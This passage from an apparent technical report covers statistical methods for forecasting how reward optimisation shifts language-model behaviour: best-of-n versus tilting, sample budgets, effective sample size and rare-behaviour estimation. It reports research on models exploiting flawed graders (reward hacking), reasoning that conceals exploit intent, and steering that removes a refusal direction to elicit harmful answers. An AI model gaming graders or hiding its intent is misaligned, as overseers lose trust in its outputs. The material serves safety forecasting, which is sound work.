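| 16 | 1.60 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 2.20 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.75 |

The matching β grows slowly with n, rising by only about 0.6 from n = 16 to n = 64. The best-of-n and tilted distributions also differ more as n grows, by about 0.1 nats at n = 4 and 0.4 at n = 64. Best-of-n narrows the spread of rewards, while tilting a normal distribution leaves its standard deviation at 1. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino cite a proof that best-of-n approaches the tilt asymptotically under simplifying assumptions, but add that it need not match the tilt at finite n.

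Two variants of best-of-n come closer to the tilt by design. In soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random by its tilt weight, β sets the target and n determines how closely the method approximates it. Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(βr) divided by its mean. They also show that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, CV² is at most (e^β − 1)²/(4e^β). At β = 1 and n = 8, this guarantees a divergence below 0.04 nats. At β = 10, guaranteeing even 0.1 nats would take about 52,000 responses, so the bound is of little use under strong optimisation.

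The other variant, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution and returns the best response. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino describe it as a close approximation to the tilt when rewards are uniformly distributed. If the Poisson distribution has mean λ and one redraws any count of zero, averaging n · U^(n−1) over the possible counts gives a multiplier proportional to exp(λU), which is an exponential tilt of strength λ with the quantile as the reward. For uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the quantile equals the reward, so the match is exact. For any other reward, best-of-Poisson still uses only ranks, so a few extreme scores can make it differ from the tilt, as they do for ordinary best-of-n.

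## How many samples are enough

A forecaster with a fixed sampling budget can use more prompts or draw more responses to each one, and the best split depends on the kind of forecast.

### The standard error of the linear forecast

The linear forecast is β times the average of M within-prompt covariances, each estimated from N responses. Let B be the variance of the true covariance from prompt to prompt. Let W be the variance of (f − mean f)(r − mean r) among the responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of those that training will use,

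variance of the average covariance ≈ B/M + W/(MN).

Only more prompts reduce the between-prompt part, B/M. The within-prompt part, W/(MN), depends only on the total number of responses. With a fixed total, by this formula, it is therefore better to use many prompts with few responses each. The formula omits a term that shrinks as 1/(MN²). This term matters when N is very small, because each prompt's mean reward is then poorly estimated.

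For the eight responses to the user with a false belief, W is 0.077. Suppose the other prompts are similar, except that their true covariances have a standard deviation of 0.1, so B is 0.01. The table shows different ways to divide a budget of 16,000 responses at β = 1, with the extra term included.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 0.36 |
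| 4 | 4,000 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 125 | 0.92 |

Anything from 2 to 8 responses per prompt works about equally well here, while 128 nearly triples the error. If new prompts are harder to obtain, it is better to draw more responses from each. When adding a prompt takes as much of the budget as drawing c responses, the variance is lowest at about N = √(c · W/B) responses per prompt, which gives 12 for c = 20.

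A small pilot run is enough to estimate both B and W. The variance of the estimated covariances across the pilot's prompts is roughly B + W/N, so subtracting W/N gives an estimate of B. If the forecaster samples every prompt in the training set, B no longer matters, because the forecast covers only those prompts.

The easiest way to get a standard error is to compute the forecast shift separately for each of the M prompts, take the standard deviation of these shifts and divide by √M. The result includes both parts of the variance, and the method also works for the reweighted forecast. A bootstrap, which recomputes the forecast on many random resamples of the data, gives a standard error for quantities without a simple formula, such as a forecast at the β that matches a planned KL divergence.

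The bootstrap has to resample whole prompts, with all their responses. Responses to the same prompt share that prompt's covariance, so they are not independent evidence about the average. With 500 prompts and 32 responses each, treating all 16,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.50. If many prompts come from the same template, the forecaster should resample whole templates.

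### Effective sample size

The reweighted forecast needs more responses per prompt, because a few of them can end up with most of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w = exp(βr) and the sums run over one prompt's responses. It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. For the eight responses it is 6.0 at β = 1 and 2.8 at β = 3.

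The formula comes from comparing two variances. Write μ for the feature's mean under the tilted distribution. For large N, a Taylor expansion gives the variance of the weighted forecast as about

E₀[w²(f − μ)²] / (N · Z²) = E_β[(w/Z) · (f − μ)²] / N.

Now assume that, under the tilted distribution, a response's weight is uncorrelated with (f − μ)². The average of their product is then the product of their averages, and the variance becomes κ · Var_β(f)/N, where κ = E₀[w²]/Z² also appears in the bias of the forecast. The average of f over n responses drawn directly from the tilted distribution would have variance Var_β(f)/n. The two variances are equal when n = N/κ. Replacing κ with its sample value, N · Σw²/(Σw)², gives the formula n = (Σw)²/Σw².

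Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this argument to a 1992 technical report by Kong, fill in the missing steps and object to most of them. The derivation ignores the bias of the weighted forecast, which can be large when N is small. It relies on Taylor expansions whose remainders may not be small, as Kong and his co-authors acknowledged. It also assumes independent samples from a single distribution.

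A textbook by Owen gives a shorter derivation, which Elvira and colleagues also discuss. If the weights are fixed numbers attached to independent values of equal variance, the weighted average of those values is exactly as precise as an unweighted average of (Σw)²/Σw² such values. In a forecast, though, the weight and the feature come from the same response and are usually related.

How much this matters depends on the feature. For agreement among the eight responses at β = 3, the Taylor formula without the assumption about the weights gives an effective sample size of 3.4, so the usual 2.8 is slightly too low. For the mean reward, the usual effective sample size is too high. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, putting f = r into the variance formula gives an effective sample size smaller than the usual one by a factor of 1 + β²σ², which is five at βσ = 2. Elvira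 and colleagues simulate an equivalent problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution from samples of a shifted one. The usual effective sample size was too high at all three sample sizes they tried (4, 16 and 256), and the gap grew with the shift.

Despite these faults, the statistic is useful for judging bias. The earlier approximation for the bias of a reweighted forecast can be rewritten as

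bias ≈ −(E_2β[f] − E_β[f]) / ESS.

If doubling β would raise the feature by another 10 percentage points, a forecast made with an effective sample size of 10 per prompt would be about 1 point too low.

### Normally distributed rewards

For rewards with a normal distribution, one can work out how quickly the effective sample size falls. With a mean of zero, E₀[w] is exp(β²σ²/2) and E₀[w²] is exp(2β²σ²), so κ = exp(β²σ²). The KL divergence of the tilted distribution is β²σ²/2. Hence

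ESS/N = exp(−β²σ²) = exp(−2 · KL).

| KL, in nats | ESS as a share of N | Responses per prompt for an ESS of 10 | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 27 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 14% | 74 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 546 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 220,000 | 148 |

Reweighting is therefore practical up to about 2 nats, but at 5 nats it needs more samples than most budgets allow. The limit depends on the reward's distribution and can be much higher if the reward has an upper bound.

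The last column comes from a well-known result that seems to require far fewer samples. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, under conditions that often hold in large systems, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient. For samples much smaller than this, they construct a feature that every sampled response will probably have but few responses from the tilted distribution have. The feature is a weight below a certain cut-off. Reweighting cannot correct the forecast, because the sample contains no responses above the cut-off.

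The two requirements differ because they measure error differently. The effective sample size reflects the variance, which depends heavily on rare responses with very large weights. At 5 nats, the tilted distribution is centred 3.2 standard deviations above the base model's mean reward, and about one base-model response in 1,300 scores that high. But E₀[w²] depends mostly on responses about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 8 billion scores that high. A forecaster almost certainly won't see one, so the typical error is smaller than the variance would imply. Chatterjee and Diaconis instead measure the average absolute error, which these responses affect less.

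Their coin-tossing example reweights 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin with a 70% chance of heads. In this case, exp(KL) is about 3,700 samples, while the variance criterion requires about 2.8 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the variance can be infinite even when the average absolute error is moderate.

The theorem does not guarantee that exp(5), or about 148, responses are enough at 5 nats. It gives only the order of magnitude, and variation in log(w/Z) under the tilted distribution makes its threshold imprecise. For normal rewards, the standard deviation of log(w/Z) is √(2 · KL), or about 3.2 at 5 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 24 in the number of responses in either direction.

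*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate threshold with an exact condition. Applied to the estimate of Z, it requires N to be much larger than w/Z for nearly every response from the tilted distribution. If rewards are normally distributed, requiring N to exceed w/Z for about 98% of that distribution gives N = exp(KL + 2√(2 · KL)). This is 12 responses at 0.5 nats, 403 at 2 nats and about 83,000 at 5 nats. These are within a factor of three of the numbers needed for an effective sample size of 10, so the two approaches lead to similar budgets at the KL divergences where reweighting is feasible.

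### A healthy statistic and a wrong forecast

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every feature. Elvira and colleagues give the extreme case where the target and sampling distributions are identical. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size equals the number of samples, N, but the relative error in an event's estimated probability still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

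One remedy, which they and Owen both suggest, is to multiply each weight by |f| before applying the formula. For a yes-or-no feature this gives the effective sample size among the responses that have it. At β = 3 it is 1.5 for the three responses that agree with the user. The result changes if one relabels the feature as "does not agree", which gives 1.6, so it is worth computing both and using the smaller. For features such as length, which have no natural zero, the forecast's own standard error is more informative. For a single prompt, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give its square as

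Σ w̄² · (f − forecast)²,

where w̄ is a response's weight divided by the sum of the weights. At β = 3 the standard error is 26 percentage points for the eight responses alone.

Intervals from such formulas are often too narrow in small samples. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* when they used logged data to predict how well new recommendation policies would do. They replace N in the interval with 1 + N(ESS − 1)/ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size. This widens the interval when ESS is low, and the width grows without limit as ESS approaches 1. In their simulations, the change reduced the sample size needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

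No adjustment of this kind helps if the sample misses rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose that, on every prompt, one response in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward and scores 9.3. The other responses' rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The feature appears in every exploiting response and in 10% of the rest, whatever their reward. At β = 1, the exploiting responses make up 49% of the tilted distribution, so the feature's true prevalence is 54%.

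A sample of 200 responses to one prompt has a 98% chance of containing no exploiting response. When it contains none, the effective sample size is about 156, the largest weight is about 2% of the total, and the forecast is 10%, so everything looks fine.

Averaging over 500 such prompts barely helps. About ten of them will contain an exploiting response, which takes nearly all of its prompt's weight. The average forecast rises to 11.8%, with a 95% interval from about 10.7% to 12.9%. The sign of a problem is that the effective sample size is close to 1 on those ten prompts. The average or median effective sample size will not reveal this, so it is important to check the lowest values and read the responses behind them.

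The exp(KL) rule fails here as well. The true KL divergence is 3.9 nats, so the rule suggests about 50 responses, which is too few because the divergence averages over two very different groups. The condition from Beh and colleagues correctly requires N to be much larger than w/Z, which is about 4,900 for an exploiting response. However, one can only calculate this value after finding such a response.

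### Other checks

Chatterjee and Diaconis distrust any check that is itself a weighted estimate. They prove that a test based on the estimated variance will probably declare success by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of up to a million samples, but comparison with the known answer showed this was misleading.

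"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" proposes testing whether a sample is large enough by the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggests 0.01 as a possible threshold. A forecaster can average this share over prompts. A small share is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient, as the paper's own counterexample shows. The case of the exploiting responses is modelled on that counterexample. The 0.01 threshold is also strict for a forecast that averages over many prompts, because it requires at least 100 responses per prompt.

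The Pareto k diagnostic uses the whole upper tail of the weights. Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest N/5 or 3√N weights, whichever is fewer, so 95 weights when N = 1,000. The fitted shape, k, measures how heavy the tail is. A distribution with k of 0.5 or more has infinite variance, and one with k of 1 or more has no finite mean. The method also replaces the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted curve, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

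In simulations, the smoothed estimates were usable up to a k of about 0.7. Halving the error normally takes four times as many samples, but the measured convergence rates imply about five times as many at k = 0.5 and ten times as many at k = 0.7. The documentation in *diagnostics.R*, a file in the R statistics package loo, now gives an upper limit for k of 1 − 1/log₁₀(N) or 0.7, whichever is smaller, where N is the number of samples. The limit is 0.5 for 100 responses and 0.62 for 400. For eight responses it is negative, so the diagnostic is of no use.

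A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so the true variance of the weights is finite. Checking k is still worthwhile because a finite sample can behave as if the variance were infinite, as Vehtari points out in *Pareto-khat diagnostics*. But k depends only on the observed weights, so it would look acceptable on most of the prompts that have exploiting responses the sample missed.

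Another check, which needs no theory, is to split each prompt's responses in half at random and make a forecast from each half. If the two forecasts differ by more than the developer could tolerate, there are too few responses. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are enough, because both halves have the same bias and may lack the same rare responses.

The other check is to compare the average of the two half-sample forecasts with the forecast from all the responses. In the running example at β = 3, the average forecast is 61.1% with 16 responses per prompt and 62.3% with 32. Because the bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, the remaining error should be about as large as this 1.2-point change. Adding it to 62.3% suggests 63.5%, which is the true value. This extrapolation is unsafe if the change from N/2 to N is no smaller than the change from N/4 to N/2.

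When responses are too rare for any of these checks to detect, the best protection is to draw a very large sample on a few prompts. In the exploit example, 10,000 responses to each of ten prompts would include about ten exploiting responses. Drawing 200 responses to each of 500 prompts would produce about the same number, but the larger samples per prompt would move the prompts' forecasts far from 10%, making the disagreement with the main sample easy to notice.

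### When to report a number, a sign or nothing

The decision depends on the accuracy the developer needs. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

| Report | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A number with an interval | The whole-prompt interval is narrow enough to act on. Most prompts have an effective sample size of at least 10, and reading the responses on the worst prompts turns up no sign of a missed tail. The bias formula and the change from N/2 to N both imply an acceptable error. |
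| A sign only | The interval excludes zero, and the sign is the same in both halves, at N/2 and N, and at every β up to the planned one. The size is still changing, or the effective sample size is between about 2 and 10. |
| Nothing | The interval is wide and includes zero, the sign changes between halves, a few responses determine the result, or the planned KL is close to log N, the most that the samples can represent. |

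A narrow interval around zero is still a numerical forecast, since it is evidence that the feature will hardly change. The predicted direction of change is often reliable even when the predicted size isn't, because a small sample usually pulls the forecast towards the base model's prevalence but not past it.

With eight responses per prompt, the running example at β = 3 has an effective sample size of 2.8, so the forecaster should report only that agreement will rise. With 128 responses per prompt, the effective sample size is about 45 and the bias is about 0.3 percentage points, so the forecaster can report how much agreement will rise if the other conditions hold. A forecaster who can't sample that many responses can report the size of the change for a smaller β and only its direction for the planned β.

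## Rare features

Developers often worry most about behaviours that the base model hardly ever shows, such as exploiting a flaw in a grader. A reward that strongly favours such a behaviour can make it common. Forecasting this increase requires knowing the rewards of responses that show the behaviour, but an ordinary sample contains very few such responses.

### Ten hits in 10,000 samples

Suppose that 0.1% of the base model's responses to a prompt have a feature, and a forecaster draws N = 10,000 responses. Call each sampled response with the feature a hit. The number of hits has a mean of pN = 10 and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)) = 3.2, so the estimated prevalence has a relative standard error of

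√((1 − p)/(pN)) = 0.32.

*Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (Piatti, Iannucci and Cass, 2026) gives the same formula for rare paths in simulated random processes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion, to show how imprecise such counts are. For ten hits in 10,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%.

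The reward gap d is also hard to estimate. If rewards have a standard deviation of σ in both groups and there are k hits, the variance of the estimated gap is σ²/k + σ²/(N − k). With ten hits the second term is negligible, so the standard error is σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. A true gap of 0.5σ would typically give a 95% interval from −0.1σ to 1.1σ, so even the sign of the gap would be uncertain.

Strong optimisation magnifies the error. With normally distributed rewards, σ = 1, β = 4 and d = 1.73, the log-odds rise by βd = 6.9, which takes the feature's prevalence from 0.1% to 50%, as in an earlier example. The standard error of βd is 4 × 0.32 = 1.26, and including the error in the initial prevalence raises the standard error of the forecast log-odds to 1.30. The 95% interval for the forecast prevalence is about 7% to 93%.

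That calculation relies on both groups having the same variance. Reweighting the samples avoids the assumption, at the price of a larger error. Only hits contribute to the numerator of the reweighted forecast, which is the average of f · w with w = exp(βr). Its relative variance is approximately

κ₁/(pN), where κ₁ = (mean of w² among hits) / (mean of w among hits)².

If rewards are normally distributed, κ₁ = exp(β²σ²), so the relative standard error is exp(β²σ²/2)/√(pN). The table gives this error for σ = 1. It also gives the best-scoring hits' share of the total weight of all hits, for ten hits with typical rewards from this distribution.

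| β | Relative standard error | Weight on the best hit | Weight on the best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 52% | 32% | 51% |
| 2 | 234% | 57% | 77% |
| 3 | 2,800% | 75% | 90% |

At β = 2 the forecast depends mostly on one or two responses and is likely to be too low. The ten typical hits have a mean weight of 3.8, while the true mean is 7.4, because much of the true mean comes from hits that score higher than any of the ten. The effective sample size for the whole sample would not show either problem, because it depends almost entirely on the other 9,990 responses.

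### No hits at all

If a feature has prevalence p, the probability of drawing no hits in N responses is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN). Setting this to 5% gives pN = −ln 0.05 = 3.0, so a sample without hits puts a 95% upper limit of 3/N on the prevalence, which is 0.03% for 10,000 responses. It provides no lower limit. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The reward gap cannot be estimated from such a sample either, because there is no hit to score. A count of zero is realistic even in a large sample. In one experiment described later, 19 of 174,760 naturally sampled answers exploited the judge, and at that rate 10,000 answers would contain no exploit about a third of the time.

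The limit applies only to the prompts in the sample. If the 10,000 responses came from 100 prompts, as many as 3% of all prompts could trigger the behaviour every time and still be missing from the sample. The limit also depends on the labeller. If it detects only 20% of cases, the upper limit on the true prevalence rises from 0.03% to 0.15%.

If the reward has a maximum, an upper limit on a feature's prevalence in the base model also limits its forecast prevalence after optimisation. For a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, if the base model passes with probability s, then Z is at least s · exp(β), so the tilt multiplies any response's probability by at most 1/s, however large β is. If the model passes half the time, a feature below 0.03% stays below 0.06%. If it passes 1% of the time, the limit is 3%, which may be too high to be reassuring. Best-of-16 multiplies any response's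 probability by at most 16, whatever the reward, so its limit is 0.48%. For KL-regularised training against a reward model with no known maximum, a sample without hits gives no useful limit.

### Measuring the gap on elicited responses

A forecaster can count how often the feature appears in natural samples and measure the reward gap on separate responses that the model is instructed to write with the feature. With 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, as in the samples that Shapira and colleagues elicited, the gap on one prompt has a standard error of σ√(2/64), or 0.18σ, even if the model almost never agrees without being instructed to. Averaging over prompts reduces the error further. The instruction has to be left out of the prompt when the reward model scores the response, because otherwise the reward would measure how well the response follows the instruction.

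This method assumes that elicited responses have the same rewards as natural responses with the same feature. If they don't, the estimated reward gap can be wrong, and an error of e in the gap shifts the forecast log-odds by βe. Drawing more elicited responses does not reduce this error. At β = 4, overestimating the gap by half a standard deviation multiplies the forecast odds by 7.4.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* (2026) provides evidence that natural and elicited responses can differ greatly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on solutions that exploit flawed graders of coding problems. They then searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint, and in only 16.7% of 192 at a later one. Early exploits looked accidental,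 as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce exploiting code. A model told to exploit the grader would presumably plan to do so openly. This difference may not matter if the reward depends only on the final code, but if a judge also reads the reasoning, the gap measured on elicited responses could have the wrong sign.

One check is to score the few natural hits alongside the elicited responses, although with only ten hits this would usually miss a difference of half a standard deviation. Another is to compute how probable the elicited text is under the base model with the original prompt. EleutherAI did this for five-word openings of exploit-related reasoning. Openings from a fine-tuned copy of the same model had an average log-probability of −15.8, while those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8, a gap of 13 nats, or a factor of about 440,000 in probability. It therefore matters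 which model writes the elicited responses.

### Sampling from a modified model

Likelihood ratios can correct for the difference between elicited and natural responses, if the forecaster can compute token probabilities. Let q be a modified copy of the model that shows the feature often. The estimate of prevalence from N of its responses is

(1/N) · Σ f(yᵢ) · π0(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x).

Averaging over q cancels the q in the denominator and leaves the sum of π0 · f, which is p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as q can produce every response that has the feature and that the base model can produce.

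Suppose p = 0.1%, and the modified model shows the feature half the time but keeps the relative frequencies of responses with the feature the same as in the base model. Each response with the feature then has a ratio of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 500 samples the relative standard error is 4.5%, compared with 141% for 500 ordinary samples. In practice, the ratios vary between responses. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the error is 9%. With a standard deviation of 3 it is about 570%, which is worse than ordinary sampling.

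Angell and colleagues build the modified model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations during generation. To make harmful answers more likely, they partly remove a direction associated with refusal. For sycophancy, they add the average difference between activations on sycophantic and other responses. To keep the ratios from varying too much, they can either switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens cancel out of the ratio, or mix the two models' probabilities at each token. They choose the steering strength and the other settings by searching on a subset of the prompts.

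Mixing the two models at each token ensures that the modified model can write anything the original can, but it limits the ratio only weakly. With equal shares, the ratio can double at every token and reach about a million after 20 tokens. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response instead, and using the mixture's probability in the denominator, limits the ratio to 2. The error is then roughly no worse than that of ordinary sampling with half as many responses.

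Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests and found that estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 samples can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. They also tested sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The advantage was larger for sycophancy because it was rarer. These results support the method down to about 10⁻⁴. Below that, the 10,000-sample benchmark is unreliable, and the main comparison leaves out requests for which the benchmark found no harmful answer. The paper lists much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², but ordinary sampling could not confirm them.

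The probability of a rare feature can depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. One rewording of a request raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but ordinary sampling confirmed that they were not all noise. With 100 samples per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from this model rose from 11% to 61% with the most harmful rewording.

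Labelling errors are especially harmful here. In the example above, responses without the feature have a ratio of about 2, while responses with it (hits) have a ratio of 0.002. One ordinary response mislabelled as a hit therefore counts as much as 1,000 real hits, and adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate when the true prevalence is 0.1%. The forecaster should read the hits with the largest ratios by hand to catch such errors.

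Angell and colleagues estimate only prevalence, but the same samples can also be used in the forecast. Multiplying each term by exp(βr) gives an estimate of A, the hits' contribution to Z. Ordinary samples give an estimate of B, the contribution of all other responses. The forecast for the prompt is A/(A + B). This uses each set of samples for the part of the distribution it covers well.

### An unbiased estimate that is almost always too low

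EleutherAI used likelihood ratios in a harder setting, and the estimates failed at early checkpoints. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then sampled reasoning from it and had the original model continue from the opening words. They compared the corrected estimates with the exploit rate in ordinary samples.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
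|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but this uncertainty is far smaller than the error of five orders of magnitude. The openings all led towards deliberate exploits, whereas most early exploits were accidental.

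An invented example shows how this can happen with an unbiased estimate. Suppose p = 0.1% and 99% of natural hits are accidental, but the modified model writes an accidental hit only once in a million responses. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly contain no accidental hits, and the estimate will be about 0.001%, a hundredth of the true value. About once in 2,000 runs, an accidental hit appears with a ratio of 990, which raises the estimate to 198%. The estimates average to the correct value over all runs, but no single run comes close to it.

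The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more informative than their level. The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. When one more checkpoint was included, every type that emerged ranked above every type that did not. However, there were only 16 cases, and the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning and caution that a real reinforcement learning run would be harder to predict. Calculating a slope also requires checkpoints from the run, so it can give an early warning but not a forecast from the base model alone.

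### When self-normalising makes the estimate worse

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N would have prevented an estimate of 140%, but for a rare event it can lose most of the benefit of using a modified model.

The two estimates differ most clearly when the modified model writes only hits, in the same proportions as the base model. Every ratio then equals p, so the ordinary estimate is exactly p after a single sample. The self-normalised estimate divides the sum of the weights by itself, so it is 100% whatever p is. Its denominator should also include weights from responses without the feature, but the modified model writes none.

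For a large N, the self-normalised estimate has the lowest variance when q is proportional to π0 · |f − p|. This q puts half of its probability on hits and half on other responses, and the relative standard error is 2(1 − p)/√N, or 9% for 500 samples. The ordinary estimate, which divides by N, has no such lower limit on its error. In practice, the self-normalised estimate also requires the responses without the feature to resemble the base model's, and a steered model may write quite different ones. Dividing by N is therefore better for estimating prevalence when exact probabilities are available.

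Self-normalising causes less trouble when the aim is to obtain examples of a behaviour, because the overall probability then doesn't matter. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find low-reward responses during training and make them less likely. The samples come from a second model trained to imitate the current policy tilted towards low rewards. That model's training objective heavily penalises missing any part of the tilted distribution, so that the samples cover many kinds of bad output. A forecaster could train a similar model towards high-reward responses with a given feature, which might find some of the routes that instructions and steering miss.

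### Extrapolating from the tail

Sometimes a behaviour is rare on average because only a few prompts trigger it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of the behaviour separately for each prompt, then predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

The method converts each probability P to a score, −log(−log P). If the scores have a Gumbel tail, a common form for extreme values, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a P of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a P of at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −log P falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75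 again, which predicts a P of at least 0.56% for one prompt in 10,000 and at least 2.1% for one in 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, these forecasts of the largest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they were based on. Jones and colleagues warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, and that the sample may not reach the true tail. The method also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution. Most tests used the probability of a specific output or keyword, which a developer can compute without repeated sampling.

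The method forecasts prevalence and cannot estimate the reward gap, but the spread of prevalence across prompts also affects a reward forecast. Suppose βd = 3 and the average prevalence is 0.1%. If every prompt has that prevalence, the forecast is 2.0%. If 1% of prompts have a prevalence of 10% and the rest have none, the forecast is 69% on those prompts and 0.7% overall.

Other methods extrapolate from a model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a small transformer's top prediction on a random input would be a chosen token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. One method split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance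 sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tends to overestimate their probability, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. They propose multilevel splitting, which keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. Five steps that each keep 10% correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁵. In the ideal case, 1,000 activations per step give a relative error of about 21%, compared with about 450% for ordinary sampling with the same 5,000 draws. In their experiments, splitting often scored better than recombination when errors in either direction counted equally, but recombination could score better when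 underestimates counted for more. All of this work concerns single tokens in models of one to four layers, so it is unclear whether it would help with a feature of a long response.

### Smoothing small counts

Smoothing replaces a raw count with a less extreme estimate. A common rule adds half a hit and half a non-hit, so that no hits in 10,000 samples gives a prevalence of 0.005% instead of zero. This helps when the next step takes a logarithm or a ratio. From a prevalence of zero, the odds formula would forecast zero at every β, and a score based on relative error would be infinite if the behaviour then appeared. Wu and Hilton's score can become infinite in this way, and they prevent this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu change the score so that it stays finite at zero without adjusting the estimates.

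The half-hit should be added once, to the total count across all prompts. Adding it to each prompt separately can outweigh the observed data, because with eight responses per prompt, a prompt without hits would get an estimated prevalence of 0.5/9 = 5.6%.

A forecaster can also smooth the reward gap by pulling it towards the gaps of similar features. If those gaps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3σ, an estimate from ten hits should keep 47% of its size, so a measured gap of 0.8σ becomes 0.38σ. Its standard error falls from 0.32σ to 0.22σ. Smoothing improves average accuracy across many ordinary features, but it is a poor choice for suspected exploits, because their gaps may be far larger than usual and smoothing would hide the difference.

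### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary samples | A large sampling budget | Prevalence and gap | Error grows quickly with β |
| Elicited responses | An instruction that produces the feature | Gap only | Natural responses may have different rewards |
| Modified model with likelihood ratios | Token probabilities, and usually model weights | Prevalence, gap and the reweighted forecast | Misses natural routes to the behaviour |
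| Extrapolation across prompts | A probability for each of at least 100 or so prompts | Prevalence on the worst prompts | The tail may change shape |
| Extrapolation from activations | Internal activations | Probability of a single token | Untested on long responses |
| Smoothing | Rates or gaps of comparable features | A steadier prevalence or gap | Hides unusual features |

A developer who has the weights can reasonably draw ordinary samples first, then use a modified model and check that its corrected prevalence agrees with the count from the ordinary samples. Ten hits in the ordinary samples are too few for a forecast, but enough to reveal an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100.

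## Why a real training run departs from the forecast

The error of a forecast has two parts. If each term stands for the mean of the feature, then

outcome − forecast = (trained policy − tilted distribution) + (tilted distribution − estimate).

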